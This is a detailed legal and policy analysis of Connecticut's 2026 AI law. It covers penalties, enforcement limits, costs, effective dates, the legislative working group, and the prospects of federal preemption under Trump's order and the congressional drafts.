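The penalties could deter the company if each customer counts as a separate violation. Suppose a proper sign-up process would cost it $1 million, and it thinks the attorney general has a 5% chance of catching it without one. If it cares only about money, it will comply once the penalty exceeds $20 million, since 5% of $20 million is $1 million. With 30,000 customers, that is about $667 each, well below the $5,000 maximum. A companion app with 100 Connecticut users would face at most $500,000, so a $1 million safeguard would cost more than the penalty. The penalties may therefore deter large companies better than small ones, although the companion rules apply to both.

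For companions, the maximum CUTPA penalty for a willful violation is five times the penalty in the last draft before the final amendment. Lawmakers set a higher maximum for another violation in the same session. Platforms that fail to remove a fake intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request can owe up to $25,000 a day, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's CUTPA advisory, *2026 Legislative Session* (2026).

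Companies also have reasons to comply besides the fine. An injunction can force a company to change its product, and a lawsuit can expose internal documents. States can get much larger sums by acting together, as they did in August's settlement with Meta.

### When can private people sue?

In an ordinary private suit under CUTPA, the court may award punitive damages and attorneys' fees, and people can sue as a class. In the past, legislators mostly made such suits easier. In 1979 they let people sue businesses they had not dealt with directly, and in 1995 they added a right to a jury trial.

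The Act's sections on subscriptions, hiring software, generated media and companions in general each bar private suits in three ways. Only the attorney general may enforce them, CUTPA's provision on private suits does not apply, and nothing in them creates a private right of action. Wiggin and Dana calls this a "belt-and-suspenders approach". The firm traces attorney-general-only enforcement under CUTPA to the state's 2022 data privacy act and counts a rise from four such provisions to twelve in the 2026 session. Its count includes section 1 of the Act, which the General Assembly repealed when it rewrote the subscription rule, so the correct total is eleven.

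These barriers apply only to violations of the new rules. If a company lies about what its AI subscription includes, a customer who loses money can still sue under CUTPA's general ban on deception. A family can still sue a chatbot company for negligence.

Section 6, on AI companions for minors, reserves enforcement "solely" to the attorney general but omits the other two barriers. Wiggin and Dana read it as barring private suits. That is probably right, since "solely" would otherwise mean nothing, and the Senate had just dropped an express right for young users and their parents to sue. A parent's lawyers could reply that legislators used the longer wording in section 5 and must have had a reason to omit it from section 6.

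The omission may matter more in a negligence case, where courts sometimes let a plaintiff use the violation of a safety statute to prove that a company was careless. If a family relied on section 5 this way, the company would cite the sentence about private rights of action. Section 6 has no such sentence, so the family would have a somewhat better chance of using it.

Section 39, on minors' social media feeds, contains none of the three barriers. Wiggin and Dana does not count it among the sections that only the attorney general can enforce, and the Office of Fiscal Analysis expected the Department of Consumer Protection to handle violations. From January 2028, a platform could therefore face action by the department, the attorney general and private plaintiffs.

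Private plaintiffs would still have to show a loss of money or property, which is difficult when the app is free. Connecticut's Supreme Court has read this requirement broadly. In 1981 it held that a buyer who gets something other than what he bargained for has suffered a loss, even if he cannot prove the amount. In 2019 it let families of the Sandy Hook shooting victims pursue CUTPA claims for personal injuries against gun companies, but those claims concerned advertising. A court would have to extend these decisions quite far to cover a parent whose daughter watched a personalized feed without consent.

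Oddly, the feed rule is more open to private suits than the rules on chatbots and suicide, probably because section 39 came from the governor's bill and most of the others came from Maroney's. Legislators have until January 2028 to remove the difference if they did not intend it.

A reasonable argument for barring private lawsuits is that many of the new duties concern notices, and a class action over a badly worded notice could cost a small employer far more than the mistake cost anyone. But the state then has to pay for enforcing these rules, and if the attorney general is too busy to bring a case, the people the Act was meant to protect cannot enforce them themselves.

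### A cure period with little to cure

If a hiring-software violation occurs on or before December 31, 2027 and the attorney general thinks the company can fix it, he may send a notice and give the company 60 days to do so before he sues. Employers' duties begin on October 1, 2027, so the option covers just three months of violations.

The drafters may have made the period this short by accident, copying its length from an earlier state law on online privacy without allowing for the later start of employers' notice duties. The earlier law gave companies a 15-month cure period, from October 1, 2024 to December 31, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *42-529e*. Section 12 of the Act, which contains the new option, took effect on October 1, 2026, so its period also lasts 15 months, but employers have no notice duties to violate during the first 12.

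The option to cure is also weaker than the one in the earlier privacy law, which required the attorney general to send a notice if he found a curable violation. The new law lets him sue at once. The law firm Wiggin and Dana still sees the option as a sign that the legislature wants enforcement to start collaboratively.

A missed notice is hard to cure because the employer has to give it before the decision. If a hospital rejected a bookkeeper without telling her that software had ranked her, a later notice would not help her. The attorney general could ask the hospital to reconsider her application, or could accept its promise to notify future applicants.

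The option depends on the date of the violation, so it can still be used after 2027. If the hospital broke the rule on December 20, 2027 and received a notice on January 10, 2028, it would have until March 10 to fix the problem. No other part of the Act has a cure period, although the attorney general can always warn a company first.

### What the state expects to spend

The Office of Fiscal Analysis estimated the bill's cost on April 22, the day after the Senate vote. The state's fiscal year runs from July to June, so fiscal 2027 began in July 2026.

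| Agency | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | $483,556 | $628,075 | Seven new staff |
| Administrative Services | $422,000 | $222,000 | Two analysts, computer systems, bias checks |
| Comptroller | $328,519 | $393,139 | Benefits for new staff at several agencies |
| University of Connecticut | $200,000 to $500,000 | None | Workforce study |
| Office of Higher Education | $150,000 | $150,000 | Contractor for work with colleges |
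| Consumer Protection | $100,000 | $100,000 | Project manager for the verification pilot |
| Labor Department | $1,000 | None | Notices about the AI Academy |

These figures total $1.7 million to $2 million in fiscal 2027, or about 50 cents per resident, and $1.5 million in 2028. The 2028 total may be too low because the note's table omits $200,000 for Administrative Services after the first year, while its text describes that spending as annual.

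The attorney general's first-year figure is lower because it covers only nine months. With benefits, his seven new employees would cost about $887,000 in fiscal 2028. The plan was for three lawyers, two information technology analysts, a program manager and a paralegal.

The Connecticut General Assembly put no appropriation in the Act. It told several agencies to do their new work "within available appropriations", meaning with money they already had. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, the second law then allowed the state to move up to $250,000 of the attorney general's staff budget for fiscal 2027 to the Department of Consumer Protection, to register hotels and check their compliance. That is about half of the fiscal note's estimate of what his office needed for AI that year, although the money may have come from unrelated positions.

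The estimate also predates the changes to the verification pilot. Because the pilot now starts in October 2027, the Department of Consumer Protection may not need its project manager in fiscal 2027.

### Can seven people police global companies?

Even if the state fills all seven positions, it will have three lawyers to enforce the law, fewer than a large AI company can hire for one case. They will be responsible for chatbots, subscriptions, media generators and every Connecticut employer that uses hiring software.

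A small team may be enough to enforce some duties. An analyst can buy an AI subscription and save the notice, download a generated picture and check it for provenance data, or ask an AI companion whether it is human. The analyst can also check the operator's website for its suicide protocol, which must be posted there. These checks take only hours, and the evidence is easy to explain to a judge.

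Other rules, such as those on manipulative techniques and hiring notices, are much harder to check from outside. The attorney general will probably bring few such cases on his own, and may do better by joining other states, as he did over the sale of Character.AI's user data.

OpenAI and Google would find it hard to ignore a Connecticut court order because they have offices, customers and money in the United States. But five people running a companion app from abroad could ignore a judgment if the state had no practical way to collect it.

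Section 35 of the Act requires the attorney general to work with a nonprofit to appoint a technology fellow, who will advise his office on AI, cybersecurity and privacy until June 2029. One good engineer could be a big help to an office that mostly employs lawyers, but the fellowship also depends on available money.

### What is in force

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| May 27, 2026 | Lamont signs the Act; workforce study and technology fellowship begin |
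| June 2, 2026 | Second law repeals sections 1 and 33 |
| July 1, 2026 | Working group; AI becomes part of computer science in schools |
| October 1, 2026 | Whistleblower rules, AI subscriptions, provenance data, layoff question, change to discrimination law, rules for state agencies |
| December 31, 2026 | Deadline for the AI Academy and the expanded inventory of state AI systems |
| January 1, 2027 | Companion chatbot rules; anonymous channel at large frontier developers; workforce study due |
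| February 1, 2027 | Working group's report due |
| July 1, 2027 | Planning for the regulatory sandbox |
| October 1, 2027 | Hiring notices; verification pilot |
| December 31, 2027 | Last day on which a hiring violation can qualify for the cure option |
| January 1, 2028 | Minors' social media feeds; sandbox recommendations due |

As of early December 2026, everything through the October 1 row is in force, but the best-known parts of the Act, on companions, hiring notices and minors' feeds, are not.

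The attorney general's guidance could mislead people about which rules are in force. On September 16, the attorney general told consumers that they would have new rights "beginning October 1, 2026", and listed the chatbot rules and employers' written notices among them without giving their later dates. A parent who read it could reasonably think that chatbots already had to offer parental controls. The guidance, a short summary for the public, also did not explain the terms that companies find unclear, such as "substantial factor" or "evidence-based methods".

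Only a few of the Act's new duties apply to companies already, such as those on subscription notices, provenance data and whistleblower policies, so any case brought under the new duties so far could concern only those few. Investigations may also stay hidden from the public for longer. Until October, the commissioner of consumer protection could withhold records of a CUTPA investigation for at most 18 months, but the commissioner can now withhold them until the investigation closes.

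### The working group and the 2027 session

Section 18 created a working group to propose further legislation. Legislative leaders, committee leaders and the governor had until July 31, 2026 to appoint its 16 voting members, and its first meeting was due by August 31. The group must report to the General Law Committee by February 1, 2027. The committee's two chairs (Maroney and Lemar when the Act passed) and the director of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering lead the group but cannot vote.

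Businesses get eight of the voting seats, six for companies or associations that make or use AI and two for small businesses. Labor organizations and academics get two seats each. The governor picks two members of the academy, and the committee's chairs can pick anyone for the last two seats. The Act reserves no voting seat for parents, consumer groups or civil rights groups, though the chairs could choose a parent or someone from one of those groups.

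Business members could have a lot of influence because the group can act with only half its voting members, or eight people, present. A majority of those present, as few as five, can adopt a recommendation. The recommendations do not bind the legislature, which limits the risk.

The group's list of tasks is long for about five months of work. It must propose legislation on general-purpose AI models and on labels for AI-generated content on social media. It must also make recommendations on:

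- a technology court, which would hear disputes about AI and data privacy
- who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake while acting for a small business
- a permanent AI advisory council
- the protection of trade secrets

The first two could matter most. If a shop's AI agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 10, existing contract law may make the shop pay, even if a fault in the agent's software caused the error. A different rule could put some of the loss on the software's maker. A technology court could give judges more experience with such cases, but Connecticut is small and may have too few of them to keep a separate court busy.

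The 2027 session opens on January 6 and ends on June 9, so legislators will have about four months to act on the report. On February 1, the companion rules will have been in effect for one month, and the hiring notice requirement will still be eight months from taking effect. The group can suggest clearer wording for both, but it will have almost no evidence of how either works in practice.

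## Can the federal government override the law?

Congress can override state law, but a president's order alone cannot. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to oppose state AI laws. Congress has considered several proposals to override some of those laws but has enacted none, so Public Act 26-15 stands unless a court blocks part of it.

### How preemption works

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can forbid states from regulating a subject. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law would obstruct what Congress set out to do. If Congress required chatbots to disclose that they are AI exactly once a day, Connecticut could not require them to do it every hour.

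Congress can also set a minimum and let states add to it. The federal layoff law works this way, so Connecticut can ask employers who file a federal notice whether AI was involved.

A federal agency's rules can override state law too, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. A president can tell agencies how to use their powers but cannot give them new ones. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* therefore told businesses that the order changed nothing right away. It said a state law stops applying only after the Commerce Department refers the law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. But the order also lets the Justice Department challenge laws that Commerce never referred.

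### What the December 2025 order requires

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. Its text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gave several agencies jobs to do:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
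- Commerce also had to make states with listed laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
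- Two White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress.

The draft law could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the draft law, so the order does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

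### What it has produced

The attorney general created the task force in a January 9, 2026 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. In April the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 AI Act. This was apparently the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department argued that the Colorado law violated the constitutional right to equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while excusing some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

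Colorado replaced the law about three weeks later. The suit may have added pressure, but efforts to amend the law were already under way when xAI sued.

The department took a milder step in August, in xAI's suit against a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for making nude images of people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department did not take a side on whether the judge should block the law. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. Minnesota's law protects adults as well as children, so the filing does not show how the department would treat a law only about minors.

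In November the department set up another group, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The group's work concerns people who misuse AI and, as far as the announcement shows, not states that regulate it.

The Commerce list is harder to trace. Six weeks after the deadline, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) mentioned only that the list had been due. The delay affects two other tools, because the broadband penalty applies to states whose laws Commerce has identified, and the Federal Communications Commission's 90 days to open its proceeding start only when Commerce publishes the list. There are no widespread reports of a state losing broadband money over an AI law, or of a final federal disclosure standard.

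The FTC released its proposed statement on July 1, almost four months late, after a 2–0 vote, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. Under the proposal, a company that steers its AI's answers toward an undisclosed ideological goal may be deceiving its customers. The FTC argued that federal law overrides Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. But Colorado had already repealed the rules at issue, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

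The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the commission cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced (EFF (2026)). That objection looks strong, because a policy statement gives companies an agency's reading of a statute, which courts do not have to accept. The public could comment until July 31, and no final version has been widely reported.

### Has anyone in Washington gone after Connecticut?

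No federal lawsuit against Public Act 26-15, or federal threat to withhold money because of it, has been widely reported. The order singles out Colorado's law. A Commerce Department list published on time could not have included Connecticut's Act, which Lamont signed eleven weeks after the deadline.

The arguments used against Colorado also apply poorly to Connecticut. The Act does not require companies to prevent unintended discrimination, so the equal protection argument largely does not apply. The Act also does not make AI less truthful, and one of its main rules for companion chatbots is that they should not claim to be human.

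The law's required notices are a more likely target. The order told the Commerce Department to identify laws that may force AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The administration could cite the notices on subscriptions and hiring to justify listing Connecticut's law, although courts usually allow states to require companies to disclose plain facts.

Funding conditions could put more pressure on Connecticut than a lawsuit. The state's original share of the $42 billion broadband program was about $144 million, but the order threatens only what remains after the state has paid to build networks. The order also invites agencies to let a state keep a grant if it agrees not to enforce its AI laws while the grant lasts. Such an agreement would be unusually effective in Connecticut because only the attorney general can enforce most of the Act's rules on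 companies. A similar agreement would weaken California's chatbot law less, because injured users can sue under that law.

Connecticut could challenge such conditions. The Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending, and courts have often blocked presidents from adding conditions that Congress did not authorize. Attorney General Tong holds his own elected office, so Lamont could not simply promise Tong's cooperation.

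### Congress keeps trying

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators later tied a version of the ban to broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried again late that year but failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump signed his order soon afterwards.

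The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, objected in a piece that the framework protected AI companies instead of people, and later cited that piece to the FTC (EPIC, 2026).

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that offered more in exchange for preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories. House Democrats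 rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That headline probably overstates the draft, since many consumer protection rules concern how companies sell or use AI, not how they develop it.

By September, U.S. Senate negotiators were working on a different draft. It would place a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Maroney dropped a similar idea in Connecticut, though his was about discrimination.

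Neither draft has become law, and no floor vote on either has been widely reported. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse at the end of September and that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. He may have been objecting more to new duties on companies than to limits on states. But the two are hard to separate politically, because Democrats are unlikely to vote to preempt state laws without imposing duties on companies.

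Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, so a new preemption bill would need their leaders' support as well as Trump's signature. A broad override without any federal rules is therefore less likely, but a trade like the one Obernolte and Trahan proposed remains possible.

### The White House agreement

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets out four voluntary steps. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls should monitor what a model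 can do and whether it behaves as intended.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The White House did not announce a way to enforce it.

None of the reported steps concerns state law, and a promise between a president and six companies could not override a state law anyway. The agreement leaves open whether Congress should later turn the steps into law. It also calls for an audit, which section 2 of the Connecticut Act does not require. Skipping the audit breaks no law, but a company can face a court order if it fails to set up the anonymous reporting channel that Connecticut requires.

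The agreement could even give states something to enforce. If a company told Connecticut customers that outside auditors had checked its controls when none had, Tong could argue that the claim was deceptive under CUTPA. He would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

### Which parts could Congress displace?

That depends on how broadly Congress writes the federal law. The table compares two possible statutes. The narrow one follows the House draft and overrides only state laws that target AI development. The broad one overrides burdensome state AI laws but keeps the exceptions in Trump's order. The entries are estimates, because a few words in a final bill could change any of them.

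| Part of the Act | Narrow statute | Broad statute |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rules at frontier developers | Exposed | Exposed |
| Provenance data in generated media | Unclear | Exposed |
| Verification pilot | Probably safe | Unclear |
| Companion chatbots, rules for all users | Probably safe | Exposed |
| Companion chatbots, rules for minors | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| Hiring notices | Probably safe | Exposed |
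| AI subscriptions | Probably safe | Exposed |
| Minors' social media feeds | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| State agencies' use of AI | Safe | Safe |
| Layoff question, courses and studies | Safe | Probably safe |

The whistleblower rules are the most vulnerable to a federal override because they apply only to companies that train very large models or intend to. Connecticut could reply that these rules regulate employment policies, not the development of AI, and Congress might choose to exempt them. It is unclear whether a narrow federal statute would override the provenance rule, because a company might have to build the feature into its generator, or might be able to add the data after the model has made the picture.

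Congress would have to decide whether the child safety exception covers rules that protect adults as well as children, such as a suicide protocol. If the exception did not cover the protocol, Connecticut might keep it only for minors, and companies would need to know users' ages to apply it.

General laws would probably survive either statute, since Congress usually does not override state laws that don't single out the subject it is regulating. Connecticut could still sue a chatbot company for deception. The bookkeeper whom software ranked 130th could still bring a discrimination complaint, but she might lose the notice that told her about the software.

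Preemption could help or hurt residents, depending on what replaces the state rules. If the House draft replaced section 2, Connecticut would lose a whistleblower rule with a $1,000 penalty and gain federal audits and disclosures, which would probably be better for public safety. Losing the hiring or chatbot rules with no federal substitute would leave the people they protect worse off.

### The interstate commerce argument

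The federal government or a company could also argue that the Act burdens trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden such commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. Trump's order lists this among the grounds for suing states.

The Act does not favor Connecticut companies over others, so a court would probably apply the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a court upholds an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose unless the law's burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

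The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers argued that the law in effect controlled farms elsewhere. The justices rejected the challenge, holding that this effect alone does not make a law invalid, but they disagreed about how to apply *Pike*.

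By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defeat Connecticut's rules just by showing that a single national design would be cheaper. The Act is also easier to defend because its rules are limited to Connecticut. The subscription rule covers state residents, the companion rules cover personal use within the state, and the hiring rules cover employees and applicants there. A company can give teenagers in Connecticut hourly notices without changing its service elsewhere.

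Section 2 is weaker on this point because it does not limit its protections to staff who work in Connecticut, though a court could avoid the problem by reading that limit into the section.

One Second Circuit precedent helps challengers. In 2003 the court held that Vermont's law on online material harmful to minors burdened interstate commerce, partly because website operators could not easily keep Vermonters out. But companies can now locate most users fairly well, and the *Ross* decision came 20 years later. In 2018 the Second Circuit also upheld a Connecticut recycling program that based electronics makers' fees on their national market share. The commerce argument therefore looks weak against most of the Act. The First Amendment and Section 230 arguments against its rules for minors are more serious.

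### One standard or fifty?

Trump's order argues for a single standard on the grounds that start-ups find 50 sets of rules hardest to follow. Suppose a lawyer charges $10,000 to review each state's chatbot rules. Reviewing all 50 would cost $500,000, which is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and half the revenue of one that takes in $1 million.

This objection applies only partly to Connecticut's Act. The Act's rules on frontier models, subscriptions and generated media have high thresholds that spare small companies. The objection is strongest against its rules on companions and hiring software, which have no such thresholds. States also copy each other's laws, so reviewing each additional law costs less than reviewing the first.

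A better argument for national rules is that a company trains each of the largest models once for the whole country, and a catastrophe caused by one would cross state lines. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and scientific staff that Connecticut cannot match. Many state officials accept at least part of this argument. In September, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

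Supporters of state action reply that Congress has had years to write these rules. When the Connecticut House passed the bill, Tong said that "neither state nor federal law has kept pace", CT Mirror reported. Congress has not enacted the House AI task force's earlier recommendations. In September, U.S. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that they had been "rendered obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball.

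Johnson's point about obsolescence also counts against a long freeze on state laws. If AI can outgrow a federal plan in under two years, a three-year ban on state rules could keep states from responding to a danger Congress had not foreseen.

States have kept legislating since the order, but they have mostly turned from broad bills to narrower ones on chatbots, employers and catastrophic risks (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, reviewed the year's state bills and found interest from both parties, according to a December 1 announcement (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

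A federal minimum that states could exceed would protect people in states with no rules, but companies would still face differences between states. A federal maximum would remove those differences, but states could not add protections that Congress left out. A strong federal maximum is easier to justify for training the largest models, because the risks are national and Connecticut's own rules are limited. It is much harder to justify for hiring notices and crisis referrals, which a company can provide state by state at little cost.
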